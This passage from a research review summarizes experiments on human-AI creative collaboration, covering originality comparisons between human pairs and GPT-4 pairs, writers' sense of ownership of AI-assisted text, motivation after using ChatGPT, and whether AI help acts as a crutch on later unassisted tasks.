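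Human pairs also did better than students using ChatGPT in Tang and colleagues' earlier experiment when people judged the ideas, although an automated scorer had favored ChatGPT's longer answers. Dolan's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds* (2025) describes how 202 students in Germany worked with another student, with ChatGPT or with Google. They did two alternate uses tasks, imagined the consequences of a world without food, and solved a problem. Human judges rated the pairs' ideas the most original on all three divergent thinking tasks and found no meaningful difference between ChatGPT and Google.

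The human advantage did not extend to the problem-solving task, where the groups performed about equally. That is closer to the result in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, where individuals with AI at Procter & Gamble did at least as well as pairs without it.

Researchers can also deal with length by keeping the AI's replies short. In *Two-Player Alternate Uses Test* (Hemmatian, Keshmirian and colleagues, 2026), 62 students thought of uses for a book, a fork and a tin can in four-minute sessions. Each student worked once with another person, once with GPT-4 and once with a prepared list of 16 ideas. The researchers told GPT-4 to offer one idea per turn, in a single sentence. Crowdworkers rated the ideas' originality from 1 to 5. Ideas from the GPT-4 sessions scored 0.11 points lower than those from sessions with another person (interval −0.37 to 0.16).

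Hemmatian and colleagues call the two partners statistically equivalent, but they could rule out only differences larger than 0.33 points. That margin is wider than the 0.23-point gap between the prepared lists of highly creative human ideas and the lists of GPT-4 ideas.

The results also varied between students. Those who scored low on a questionnaire about how strongly they pursue their goals did 0.35 points worse with a human partner than with a list, while high scorers did 0.25 points better with GPT-4 than with a list. Students who said they had left the work to their partner had ideas that were less original when that partner was human, but not when it was GPT-4, which fits poorly with Lai's suggestion about engagement. This correlation is based on only 20 students, and the researchers describe all of these estimates as exploratory.

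The ideas people have read may matter as much as the partner they work with. Among students who started with a prepared list, those who saw highly creative human ideas later scored 0.32 points higher than those who saw GPT-4's ideas, whichever partner they had.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

The other rival to a person with AI is an AI with no person involved. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, argue that earlier experiments underrated it because they asked for an idea once and then stopped. They compared four ways of working:

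- Complementary roles: one copy of GPT-4 wrote a solution, and another scored its creativity from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. They continued until the score reached 10, which took about four exchanges.
- Identical roles: two copies of GPT-4 took turns criticizing and rewriting the solution until one of them scored it 10.
- Single AI: GPT-4 wrote one solution and didn't revise it.
- Human pairs: 102 pairs, recruited through a British university in December 2023, worked together in an online chat.

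All participants wrote solutions of 50 to 100 words to two workplace problems, poor cafeteria food and disruptive staff parties, and suggested ways for society to save water. Three trained evaluators rated the 1,212 solutions and met to settle extreme disagreements.

Both kinds of AI pair scored higher than human pairs for creativity and novelty on all three problems. The single AI also beat the human pairs on the two workplace problems, but not on the water-saving problem. Results for usefulness were less consistent, and on one workplace problem neither kind of AI pair was significantly more useful than the human pairs.

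Luan and colleagues report F statistics, which compare the variation between conditions with the variation within them. With four conditions, one can convert F into the share of all variation that the condition explains:

Share explained = 3F / (3F + degrees of freedom within conditions)

For creativity on the first problem, this is 3 × 53.76 / (3 × 53.76 + 398) = 0.29.

| Problem | Creativity | Novelty | Usefulness |
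|---|---|---|---|
| First workplace problem | 29% | 53% | 4% |
| Second workplace problem | 20% | 41% | 2% (not significant) |
| Saving water | 39% | 41% | 17% |

By a common rule of thumb, a share above 14% is a large effect. These shares cover the differences among all four conditions, not just between AI pairs and human pairs. Even so, the way of working affected how new a solution seemed far more than how useful it was.

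The experiment is weaker evidence that two AIs are better than one, because both copies were the same model and the single AI had no chance to revise. A single AI told to criticize and rewrite its own answer four times might have done as well. The human pairs also had no critic who kept sending their work back until it scored a 10.

These results may not contradict those of Lai and colleagues, because the two teams made different comparisons. Lai and colleagues compared pairs of people with pairs made up of a person and an AI, while Luan and colleagues compared pairs of people with an AI working without a human partner. Both results can hold if GPT-4 does well when it revises its own work, but people who work with it accept its early ideas and contribute fewer of their own.

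The teams also measured different outcomes. Lai and colleagues found their clearest difference in variety, which Luan and colleagues did not measure. Higher quality does not always come with more variety. In Li and colleagues' story experiment, all-AI chains got higher creativity ratings than all-human chains but were much less varied.

The findings on originality differ. One unrevised answer from GPT-4 was more novel than a human pair's answer to the workplace problems, while GPT-4o gave Lai's participants no advantage in originality after the adjustment for length. The tasks may explain the difference, because planning a staff cafeteria benefits from broad knowledge of what other organizations have tried, while thinking of an odd use for a fork requires very little knowledge. To settle the question, researchers would have to give the same task to people alone, human pairs, people with AI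 and AI alone, allow everyone to revise, and measure both quality and variety.

### AI ideas against human ideas

De Rooij and Biskjaer's *Has AI Surpassed Humans in Creative Idea Generation?* (2025) pools 115 effects from experiments that compared ideas from AI alone with ideas from people. The 17 studies were published between January 2022 and January 2025. On average, the AI ideas scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. AI's apparent advantage in originality came from a few studies with very large effects.

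The judges in these studies didn't know which ideas came from AI, according to Dolan's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* (2025). De Rooij and Biskjaer also looked separately at GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that none had a significant advantage over people. With only 17 studies, the lack of a significant advantage doesn't establish that people and AI were equally good. The human participants ranged from professional designers to crowdworkers, so their average doesn't describe any particular group.

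Bohren, Hakimov and Lalive (2024), in *Creative and Strategic Capabilities of Generative AI*, compared chatbots with a representative sample of American adults. Raters judged the chatbots' ideas more creative overall. ChatGPT did substantially better than people, while Google's Bard lagged behind, so the result depended on which model was tested, even among models from the same period.

De Rooij and Biskjaer suggest that a model asked for a creative idea returns the most likely one, which many people have already called creative. They think this may fundamentally limit what AI can do. This explanation is reasonable for a single prompt and answer, and it fits the evidence that ideas produced with AI tend to be similar. But it doesn't show a limit on systems that revise, since GPT-4's solutions in Luan and colleagues' experiment became more novel after several rounds of criticism.

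Computer Vision Center's *Human creativity still surpasses “creative” generative AI, according to recent research* (2026) reports that, in one comparison of image creation, both visual artists and the general population were much more creative than AI models, which did especially badly without human guidance. The Brighter Side of News' *AI struggles with true creativity compared to humans, study finds* adds that the researchers used Stable Diffusion because they couldn't test newer systems under the same controlled conditions.

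Most of the comparisons published in 2026 also rely on old models. Hemmatian and colleagues and Luan and colleagues used GPT-4, and Lai and colleagues used GPT-4o. Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 analysis found that people alone and AI alone performed similarly on creation tasks, but it pooled experiments from several years. Dong and Yakura did test a 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its metaphors were less varied than people's, even when it imitated their backgrounds, but this result doesn't measure the metaphors' quality.

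The finding of no significant difference therefore applies to models up to early 2025. Current models would probably score higher, at least on problems where broad knowledge helps.

### Ten problems in a row

New partners may need time to work well together. In *Augmented Learning for Joint Creativity in Human-GenAI Co-Creation*, Luan, Kim and Zhou (2025) tested whether people and ChatGPT improve with practice. In their first study, 162 people worked with or without AI on ten social and environmental problems, such as how to campaign for bike lanes or keep a park clean.

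The pairs with AI did not improve. Their scores averaged about 22, on a scale that probably multiplies novelty by usefulness, each rated from 1 to 7. The average rose by only 0.01 points per round, with an interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.25. Even the top of that interval would mean a gain of only about 2.2 points from the first problem to the tenth, or a fifth of the standard deviation of individual scores, which was about 10.

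The researchers then read the conversations and sorted what people did into three activities: proposing their own ideas and getting a response, asking the AI for ideas, and developing an idea together with it. Only joint development was associated with higher scores, by about half a standard deviation. People did less of it as the rounds went on, and increasingly asked for a new idea and moved on.

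Luan, Kim and Zhou see this decline as the main reason for the lack of improvement, but their own estimates suggest that it accounts for only a small part of it. The decline lowered scores by about 0.17 points per round, or 1.5 points over the whole session. With joint development held constant, scores would have risen by 0.15 points per round, which is still not clearly different from zero.

In a second study, 166 people dealt with staff problems at an imaginary steel company and also showed no improvement over three rounds. Refining an idea was associated with higher scores in this study, but exchanging feedback about it was not.

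The third study provides better evidence because the researchers intervened. After the first problem, a treatment group received tips on developing ideas with AI, such as combining two ideas, looking at an idea from another angle or setting a cost limit. Cambridge Judge Business School's *How human-AI interaction becomes more creative* (2025) reports that creativity then improved significantly across rounds. The advice was short and written, so a company could copy it at almost no cost.

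A person working with ChatGPT may need to write very little. In one conversation from this group, ChatGPT wrote every draft and the participant decided what to keep. The participant asked for a plan to recycle clothes, then for one that was more novel and practical. They narrowed it to mobile collection stations and craft workshops, then dropped the stations and asked for a shorter version.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much people learn from practice with AI. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* describes a reanalysis of the finding that these teams perform worse than the better partner alone. It calls that finding "overly pessimistic" because it underestimates human learning. Such learning may be harder in creative work. Someone who predicts a number can find out whether they were right,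 but someone who proposes a campaign for bike lanes rarely learns how good the idea was.

### What the person adds

If raters already like what the AI produces alone, a person has to add something the AI lacks to improve the result. The most likely candidates are choice of problem, selection, taste, knowledge of the setting, and variety. Researchers have measured variety fairly well and problem choice and selection in part, but they have hardly measured taste or knowledge of the setting.

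The best-supported finding is that human contributions add variety. Pairs of people explored more widely than people working with GPT-4o, and having people plan or revise stories in an otherwise automated chain made the stories less alike.

The evidence on choosing the problem comes mainly from Terwiesch and colleagues, who found that product ideas became more diverse when people identified the needs and AI proposed the solutions. The image study adds some support, since models did worse without human guidance. Neither result shows whether people pick more important problems than an AI would. To test that, researchers would have to judge the problems that people and AI choose, but most supply the problem and judge only the answers.

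Selection could be worth a lot. Suppose an AI writes ten ideas whose quality follows a bell curve. The best will be about 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If a person's judgments have a correlation of *r* with actual quality, the idea they pick will on average be better than a random one by:

*r* × 1.54 standard deviations

With a correlation of only 0.3, the gain is 0.46, more than many experiments find for AI assistance as a whole. But an AI can select too, and the person adds something only if they judge better than the AI or catch different mistakes. Automatic selection can fail, as the ranking model's first choice did in Meta's email test.

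People don't always select ideas well either. At Procter & Gamble, those who used AI picked their best idea less often than pairs who worked without it. *Group-AI Collaboration Enhances Creativity Performance* (2026), however, found that groups working with AI produced the most useful and original work, and linked this partly to how selectively they combined the AI's ideas with their colleagues'. People can therefore work with both a colleague and a chatbot, and the colleague may help sort through the chatbot's ideas.

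*Unlocking creativity with Artificial Intelligence* suggests that the amount of human involvement also matters. In the study, 139 business professionals and 319 other working adults were assigned to collaborate with ChatGPT to different degrees on an entrepreneurial challenge. The relationship between collaboration and creativity was curved, which the paper calls a "Goldilocks" effect, so more collaboration was not always better.

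Taste is difficult to measure because experimenters usually average several raters' scores and treat disagreement as error. An editor with good taste may see value in a story that most readers would rate as average, and averaging hides that judgment. The Brighter Side of News reports that human and AI raters of images agreed most on direct qualities such as vividness and least on originality and curiosity, which may mean that AI cannot yet replace human judges in measuring taste.

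Knowledge of the setting is the largest gap. Researchers choose tasks such as thinking of uses for a fork or ways to save water because anyone can do them. In real work, a person may know that a client hates humor, or that the company tried the same idea last year without success. The AI doesn't have this information unless someone provides it. The Procter & Gamble experiment used problems from employees' own business units, but it didn't test AI alone.

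Other claims about the human contribution are plausible but untested. In an article for Rice University's business school, Pett says people contribute social judgment, ethical reasoning and emotional intelligence. Luan and colleagues suggest that people may do better in storytelling or product design, where emotional response matters. An experiment could test this by giving an AI and an experienced employee the same real brief, then giving the AI the employee's written notes about the client. Whether the AI caught up would help show whether the employee's advantage came from information they could write down or from judgment that is harder to pass on.

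## Agency, ownership and enjoyment

People care about how it feels to make something as well as how good the result is. In most experiments, AI help weakens people's sense that the work is theirs, and some studies also find that people enjoy the work less. The size of the loss depends partly on how the tool works.

### Control, ownership and credit

A person can own a piece of work in one sense but not another. Suppose a best man asks a chatbot for a wedding speech, changes two jokes and reads it aloud. His sense of agency and his psychological ownership may both be weak, because the chatbot made most of the choices. His claimed authorship is what he tells the guests about who wrote the speech. Legal ownership depends on contracts and copyright law. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, note that OpenAI gave its customers full rights to the text its models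 wrote, but that laws differ greatly between countries. The best man may therefore have a legal right to a speech that doesn't feel like his, and may still claim to have written it.

Researchers measure ownership in different ways. Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, averaged ratings from 1 to 7 for personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. Draxler and colleagues asked participants who the text should belong to, on a slider from "me" to "AI". Because of the word "should", participants could answer by judging what was fair as much as by reporting a feeling, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

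People who feel more control generally also feel more ownership, but both feelings have several parts. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers, half of them professionals, after each had tried one of three AI writing programs that had the same functions but looked different. One presented the AI as a conversation partner, one as a set of tools with buttons and sliders, and one as magic that worked at a click. The writers' comments suggested three kinds of ownership, based on style, ideas and effort. Writers who used the conversation partner paid more attention to the AI's contribution to the ideas.

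A writer may feel that a story's plot is theirs but its sentences are not, and an average ownership score would not show the difference. Carrera and colleagues describe research by Reza and colleagues, who found that academic writers care most about owning the ideas, while creative writers care most about form and language. A tool that rewrites prose may therefore reduce a novelist's sense of ownership more than a scholar's.

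### Where the feeling comes from

*Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a theory, first developed for possessions and workplaces, that psychological ownership comes from controlling something, knowing it intimately and investing oneself in it. AI help can weaken each of these sources of ownership.

Writers have control when they decide each sentence. Someone who receives a finished paragraph can mostly just accept it, reject it or ask again. Intimate knowledge comes from working on the text. A writer who has thrown away four openings knows why the fifth is there, which someone who receives a complete story does not. Investment includes the writer's time, effort, memories, tastes and values. It is the hardest of the three to protect, because saving effort is one of the main reasons to use the tool.

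### Postcards that AI wrote

In July 2022, Draxler and colleagues asked 30 people to produce four postcards from an imaginary visit to New York and post them on a website. Each person wrote one postcard alone, changed up to 30 words in another that GPT-3 had written, chose a third from three AI versions, and was given the fourth. The upload form had an author field in which they could enter any name.

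Draxler and colleagues found that the more influence people had over text written with AI, the more they felt it belonged to them. People generally did not consider themselves the owners of text that AI had written, but they often left the AI out of the author field, a pattern the researchers call the AI ghostwriter effect.

The effect appeared again in a second study with 96 people, some of whom believed that a human ghostwriter had helped them. Participants were more willing to say that a text belonged to a human ghostwriter than to an AI one, so the gap between whom they saw as the owner and whom they named as the author was even larger with the human. They gave similar reasons for taking the credit in both cases. This suggests that people were treating AI as politicians and celebrities have long treated human ghostwriters, by signing words they did not write.

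Little was at stake in either study, since a wrong name on a postcard on a test website harms nobody. Many people also fill in an author field with their own name out of habit. Both studies took place before publishers such as *Nature* introduced rules on crediting AI. They show that people can claim authorship without feeling ownership, but not how often people would do so for a job application or a novel.

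### Longer prompts

If putting effort into a story creates a sense of ownership, people should feel more ownership of an AI-written story when they put more into the prompt. Joshi and Vogel tested this with 31 participants, who each produced four stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Participants wrote one story themselves and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate the other three from prompts of different lengths, which they wrote. They could not edit the generated stories.

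| What the person wrote | Ownership (1 to 7) | Similarity of prompt and story (0 to 1) | Mental demand (1 to 7) | Minutes of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt of 3 words | 1.80 | 0.27 | 1.61 | 5.3 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 3.90 | 0.43 | 2.68 | 3.9 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 4.57 | 0.59 | 3.90 | 8.4 |
| The whole story | 6.29 | – | 4.10 | 9.5 |

The average time for the three-word prompts is probably misleading because the times varied enormously. Compared with a three-word prompt, a prompt of 50 to 100 words recovered 47% of the lost ownership and took about 40% as long as writing the story. A prompt as long as the story recovered 62% but saved hardly any work, since it took almost 90% as long as writing the story and people found it about as mentally demanding as writing without AI.

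Writing even longer prompts did not increase people's sense of ownership in a second experiment with 34 people. Ownership averaged 4.69 for prompts of 150 to 200 words and 4.54 for prompts of 200 to 250 words, which were longer than the stories. Stories that people wrote alone scored 6.19. The remaining gap may be due to control, since the AI chose the final wording however much the person had written.

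Few users would accept a minimum prompt length, so Joshi and Vogel looked for a gentler method. They changed the submit button so that people with short prompts had to hold it down:

Holding time = maximum delay × (1 − words written / 150)

If the maximum hold is 20 seconds, a 30-word prompt requires holding the button for 20 × (1 − 30/150) = 16 seconds, and a 150-word prompt requires no hold. In an experiment with 156 people, prompts averaged 35 words with an ordinary button and 77 with this delay. A maximum of 60 seconds worked no better. Most people either kept their prompts short and waited or wrote at least 150 words, which the averages don't show.

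*Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) tested whether the button increased ownership, which the previous experiment had not done. The study involved 29 people and GPT-4.5, and also tried a slider that people with short prompts had to move up and down repeatedly. On a scale from 0 to 100, median ownership was 28 with an ordinary button, 41 with the delayed button and 48 with the slider. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the increase. People also found the delayed button and the slider more frustrating.

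Next, the researchers gave 30 other people the same tools along with AI-written questions about how to expand the prompt. With the delay or the slider, the median prompt reached about 150 words. Joshi and Vogel conclude that the questions did not increase ownership. Median ownership with the delay was higher than in the first group (59 compared with 41), but groups of about 30 are too small to show whether that difference was real.

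In both groups, ownership was more closely related to mental demand than to prompt length. One participant felt slightly closer to the story after moving the slider, "since I sort of had to work for it", although moving a slider adds nothing to a story. Effort can apparently increase a person's sense of ownership without increasing their contribution, so a high ownership score is weak evidence that someone shaped the work.

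### Comments in the margin

Having the AI comment on people's text is a less artificial way to keep them involved. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 people revised essays in Microsoft Word with two kinds of AI feedback. One kind appeared in a chat window, and the other as comments attached to particular words or sentences, like those a colleague might leave.

When people corrected grammar, word choice and style, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time from the chat and 35 from the comments. They changed 23% of the document with the chat and 7% with the comments. With the comments, they agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor to the revision, that they had been in control and that their name should appear as the reviewer. One participant said that with the chat, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay."

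The comments also took more work, with ratings of mental demand rising from 52 to 81 out of 100. Lou and colleagues call this a desirable difficulty, meaning that the extra effort leads to deeper thought. That is plausible for a student learning to revise, but less so for someone who needs to correct a routine report quickly.

It is also unclear how much the position of the feedback mattered. Chat replies averaged 302 words and could include a complete new version of the essay, while the comments averaged 29 words each. People who received comments may have felt more in control simply because they weren't offered a finished essay to paste. Joshi and Vogel describe two other studies that support this explanation. In one, suggestions of whole paragraphs reduced ownership more than suggestions of single sentences. In the other, writers felt more ownership when they accepted suggestions themselves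 than when the software inserted them automatically. Participants in Lou and colleagues' experiment revised strangers' essays, so their ownership ratings are for the revision and may not apply to people's own writing.

Another approach is to show writers which parts of the text came from AI. Carrera and colleagues describe a system by Hoque and colleagues that keeps such a record. It increased writers' sense of agency and ownership by prompting them to think about what the AI had contributed. This is a little surprising, because a record could also remind writers how little they wrote. The effect may depend on whether writers see the record while they can still change the text.

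### Suggestions in the writer's own style

AI text may also feel less foreign if it sounds like the person using it. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, had 176 people write a business email alone, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI writing coach. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of suggestions, one sentence at a time and only when people asked.

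Everyone wrote the email without help, and the proposal and cover letter with AI. On a seven-point scale, people rated their ownership 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the email, and 0.85 points lower for the cover letter. They also found the two assisted tasks about 0.9 points less demanding. These comparisons can't separate the effect of AI from differences between the three kinds of document.

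The test of personal style is more convincing. The researchers randomly chose half the participants to provide a sample of their own writing. GPT-4o identified five features of the sample, such as its tone and formality, and imitated them in its suggestions. These participants felt 0.43 points more ownership of their assisted work, even though they also used about five percentage points more AI text.

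Draxler and colleagues found no increase in ownership from training GPT-3 on people's own writing, but with only 15 people in each group, they could easily have missed one. They also told all participants that the model had learned their style, even when it hadn't. In Zhang and colleagues' study, only one group provided a writing sample, so the higher ownership in that group could come from a better match to their style, from the belief that there was a match, or from the work of providing the sample.

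Ahmed and colleagues avoided the last of these problems in an experiment with 300 people, most of whom received an AI-generated app to help them walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Everyone answered the same questions about their interests, but the AI received only some participants' answers. Among people who could not revise their app, those with a personalized one felt 0.42 standard deviations more ownership (interval 0.06 to 0.77). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the advantage did not appear among people who could revise their app.

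Being able to revise the app made no detectable difference to people's sense of ownership either. This may not contradict the idea that control creates ownership, because revising gave people only poor control over the app. After each request, the AI rebuilt the whole app without seeing the current version or any earlier requests, so a second change could undo the first. People who asked for more revisions felt less ownership, perhaps because those who disliked their app had more reason to change it.

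### Editing a poem or writing it together

People who start with a complete AI draft may lose confidence as well as ownership. McGuire, De Cremer and Van de Cruys (2024) tested this with poetry in *Establishing the importance of co-creation and self-efficacy in creative collaboration*. In their first experiment, people were more creative when they wrote a poem alone than when they edited an AI poem, even with sophisticated editing tools. In the second, this disadvantage disappeared when people wrote the poem with the AI.

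McGuire and colleagues attribute the difference partly to creative self-efficacy, the belief that one can produce creative work. An editor who starts from a finished poem gets little evidence of their own ability, while a co-writer sees their own lines become part of the result. Performance can also strengthen that belief, since someone whose poem is going well has reason to feel capable, so a link between the two doesn't prove that the belief came first.

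The paper concludes that people must be co-creators to get the benefits of generative AI. That claim goes further than the result, since writing with the AI removed a loss of creativity but did not make people more creative than they were alone. The advice is still reasonable and fits Chen and Chan's finding that AI ghostwriting made experts' advertisements worse. It differs from common practice, though, since most people with AI in Jo and Raghavan's trials asked it for a complete draft.

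People seem to doubt their creativity when they use AI for other tasks too. Faiella, Zielińska and Karwowski (2025), in *Am I Still Creative?*, surveyed 273 people and found that they were notably more confident in their creativity in general than in their creativity with AI. Those with more practice using AI for creative work were more confident in what they could do with it, according to PsyPost. Practice may build this confidence, but people who already feel capable with AI are also more likely to keep using it.

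### Going back to work without ChatGPT

The effects on enjoyment may continue after people stop using the tool. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*, ran four online experiments with 3,562 people in total. The experiments used office tasks, such as writing a Facebook post, brainstorming, drafting an email and reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both without AI.

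Fortune (2025) reports that when people went from using ChatGPT to working alone, their intrinsic motivation (interest in a task for its own sake) fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%. Their sense of control increased, according to Dataconomy (2025). For someone who had rated their interest at 5 on a seven-point scale, an 11% fall would be about half a point.

This combination is odd, because people usually enjoy work more when they feel in charge of it. One possible explanation is that writing an email unaided seems duller right after a chatbot has written one in seconds, even though the writer now decides every word. If so, the boredom could fade after an hour or a day, and the experiments would be weak evidence about people who regularly switch between working with and without AI.

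Motivation fell on the next task, which people did without ChatGPT, so the result doesn't show that they disliked using it. A company that gives staff a chatbot for some of their work may still find that they enjoy the rest less. Most of these tasks were closer to office correspondence than to art, and people who write poems or songs for pleasure might respond differently.

### Work that people remember making

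The most recent study of creators' feelings covers a wider range of work. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) asked 651 people in the United States and the United Kingdom about two of their own creative works, one made alone and one made with AI. All of them used AI at least twice a week. They mostly chose writing or visual art, and most had not earned money from either work.

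The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, first for work made without AI, then for work made with it. Authenticity means feeling true to oneself while making the work, and love means the sense that the work contains the maker's love.

| Rating (without AI, with AI) | First US group, 201 people | UK group, 250 people | Second US group, 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.14, 4.95 | 6.21, 4.97 | 6.15, 5.30 |
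| Love | Not asked | 5.60, 3.92 | 5.81, 4.69 |
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.93, 4.08 | 4.81, 4.21 | Not asked |
| Guilt | 1.48, 2.16 | 1.41, 1.84 | Not asked |
| Own rating of the work's creativity | 5.40, 4.48 | 5.36, 4.48 | Not asked |

Love showed the largest gap in the UK group, at 1.68 points. Guilt was higher for AI-assisted work but still close to the bottom of the scale, so most people felt little or none. Authenticity was above the midpoint in all three groups, even for AI-assisted work.

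All of these ratings concern work that people remembered, not work made for the study. Carson and colleagues chose this method because they doubted that people would become attached to something made in a short experiment. But participants picked both works themselves, so the two could differ in more than the use of AI. Someone might compare a quilt sewn for a grandchild with a party invitation made in five minutes with a chatbot. In the UK group, 59 people chose a craft, hobby or home improvement project as their work without AI, while 25 chose one as their work with AI.

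Some of the gaps do seem to come from such differences in effort. When the researchers adjusted for how much effort people said each work had taken, the gap in intrinsic motivation disappeared. The gaps in authenticity and love were still significant, though in some cases smaller. People in both countries are also relatively skeptical about AI, and someone who disapproves of it may remember AI-assisted work less fondly.

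In the UK group, people who gave AI a more central role reported less authenticity, but the correlation was only −0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in reported authenticity. Carson and colleagues conclude that almost any use of AI reduces authenticity. But if AI itself makes work feel less authentic, heavier use should make it feel much less so. An equally good explanation is that the two kinds of work differed in other ways, or that people were reacting more to the idea of AI than to what it did.

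The role of love is uncertain for a similar reason. In the UK group, differences in love statistically accounted for about 55% of the gap in authenticity. To test whether love causes authenticity, the researchers asked some people in the second US group to think about the parts of their unaided work they had felt passionate about, and others about the parts they hadn't. This did not significantly change ratings of love or authenticity, so the causal claim remains untested.

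### Whether people mind

Lower ownership may not matter much if the work improves and people are content with the trade, and some evidence suggests that they are. Joshi and Vogel describe an experiment in which people wrote essays and stories with AI. Participants felt less ownership when the AI was the main writer, but were still willing to give up part of their pay for its help. This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because the choice cost them money. The novelist Rie Kudan used ChatGPT for a book that won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's main literary awards, so even accomplished writers may find the trade worthwhile.

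People object when a tool takes over the part of the work they care about. When Biermann and colleagues showed hobbyist and professional writers designs for AI assistants, the writers objected that some would "overstep the boundaries" between them and the tool. Poets who tried a program that suggests metaphors felt less ownership of their poems, especially when the suggestions were very good, so improving the tool could make this problem worse. Joshi and Vogel mention both studies.

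AI may weaken the sense of ownership and agency most in skilled people. Carson and colleagues cite research in which experts lost more of both than novices did, probably because the AI replaced judgments that were part of their identity. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role in the early creative stages can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and that these effects may be worse for stronger writers. In such cases, the person loses ownership without getting better work in return.

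Even people in similar jobs feel differently about using generative AI. Lou and colleagues describe a study in which young professionals kept diaries about using ChatGPT. Some reported more creative output and satisfaction, while others felt less accomplishment because the work no longer challenged them. A manager who looked only at the team's average satisfaction could miss this difference.

Ownership also affects how people treat the finished work. Joshi and Vogel note that it can make people feel more responsible, but can also make them territorial when they write with others. A copywriter who feels little attachment to an AI-assisted slogan may therefore accept an editor's cuts more easily but check the slogan less carefully. That would fit Maier and colleagues' experiments, in which people felt less ownership of ideas that AI had rewritten and seldom developed them further.

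## When support becomes a crutch

People who usually work with AI sometimes have to work without it, for example in an exam, during an outage or for a client who forbids it. They may then do better than if they had never used it, because they learned from it, or worse, because they lost practice. Support is a crutch if it improves assisted work but leaves later unassisted work no better, or worse, than that of people who never had it.

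### How to test for a crutch

Researchers randomly assign some people to use AI on a task, then have everyone do a similar task without it. The residual effect is the AI group's score on the second task minus the other group's score.

In the invented example, stories average 4.4 with AI and 4.0 without it. In a second round, nobody has AI, and the people who never had it average 4.1 because they have practiced.

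| Former users' score in the second round | Residual effect | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 0.2 | Carry-over: part of the gain remains |
| 4.1 | 0 | Return to baseline: the gain disappears with the tool |
| 3.9 | −0.2 | Harm: former users do worse than people who never had AI |

Former users score below 4.4 in all three cases, so a drop after the tool is taken away isn't evidence of harm. Comparing people's scores with their own starting scores can also mislead. Someone who scores 4.0 both before and after using AI hasn't become worse, but has missed the 0.1 points the others gained from practice.

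Studies without a control group can't separate a decline caused by AI use from one with other causes. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) makes this point about a study by Rani and colleagues, in which people's accuracy on new items, measured right after they had used AI, declined over several weeks. The study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.

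A small experiment that finds no difference may have missed a moderate residual benefit or harm. With 30 people in each group, the effect must be about 0.7 standard deviations or larger for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is well above the average gain of 0.27 that Holzner and colleagues found for assisted work.

### Ideas, strategies and unusual uses

Kumar and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind with 1,100 people and GPT-4o. In the first, 460 people thought of unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe, and then for a fourth object without help. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups for the first three objects. One group had no AI, another saw seven AI ideas for each object and could use them freely, and the third saw seven strategies based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist that suggests moves such as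 substituting or combining things.

Neither kind of help made people's ideas more original while they were using it. This is surprising because GPT-4o's ideas scored 3.25 on a five-point scale, nearly half a point higher than the ideas of the people who saw them. Those people could have raised their scores by copying the list, but they submitted about two fewer ideas per object than they had seen. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people may have preferred to think of their own ideas or not realized that the AI's were better.

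In the final round, people who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas than people who had never had help (p = 0.009). Their ideas were also more alike, both within each person's set and across the group. People who had seen lists of ideas did not differ significantly from either other group. All three groups produced about the same number of ideas.

An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas. People wrote all the ideas in the final round, so the result can't be explained by the bias such scorers can have toward AI text. The scorer could still have skewed the result if it favored longer answers and the strategies changed how much people wrote. The researchers also chose a sample that gave them only a 70% chance of detecting a moderate effect, so they could easily have missed a small benefit or harm from the lists of ideas.

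### Answers and guidance for word puzzles

In the second experiment, 640 people worked on puzzles in which one word connects three others. They did three puzzles with or without AI and then two alone, without learning which of their answers were correct. Some of those with AI saw GPT-4o's answer. Others received guidance, which consisted of words associated with each given word and encouragement to find the connection themselves, for example by writing the words down.

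| Help in the first rounds | Result while people had it | Later result compared with people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| List of ideas | Originality about the same | No significant difference |
| List of strategies | Originality about the same, but fewer ideas | Less original and less varied ideas |
| Answers to puzzles | More puzzles solved | No significant difference |
| Guidance on puzzles | Fewer puzzles solved than with answers | Accuracy lower by 10.6 percentage points |

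Only the puzzle answers fit the definition of a crutch, and only in its mild form, because people solved more puzzles with them and later did about as well as everyone else. The strategies and the guidance had no clear benefit at first and did harm later.

The estimated loss is 10.6 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 18.6. Because everyone attempted two puzzles, that is about one extra unsolved puzzle for every five people. The interval is probably slightly too narrow, since the analysis seems to treat each person's two puzzles as independent results. If a person's two results had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would be about 14% wider, roughly 1.5 to 19.7, and would still exclude zero.

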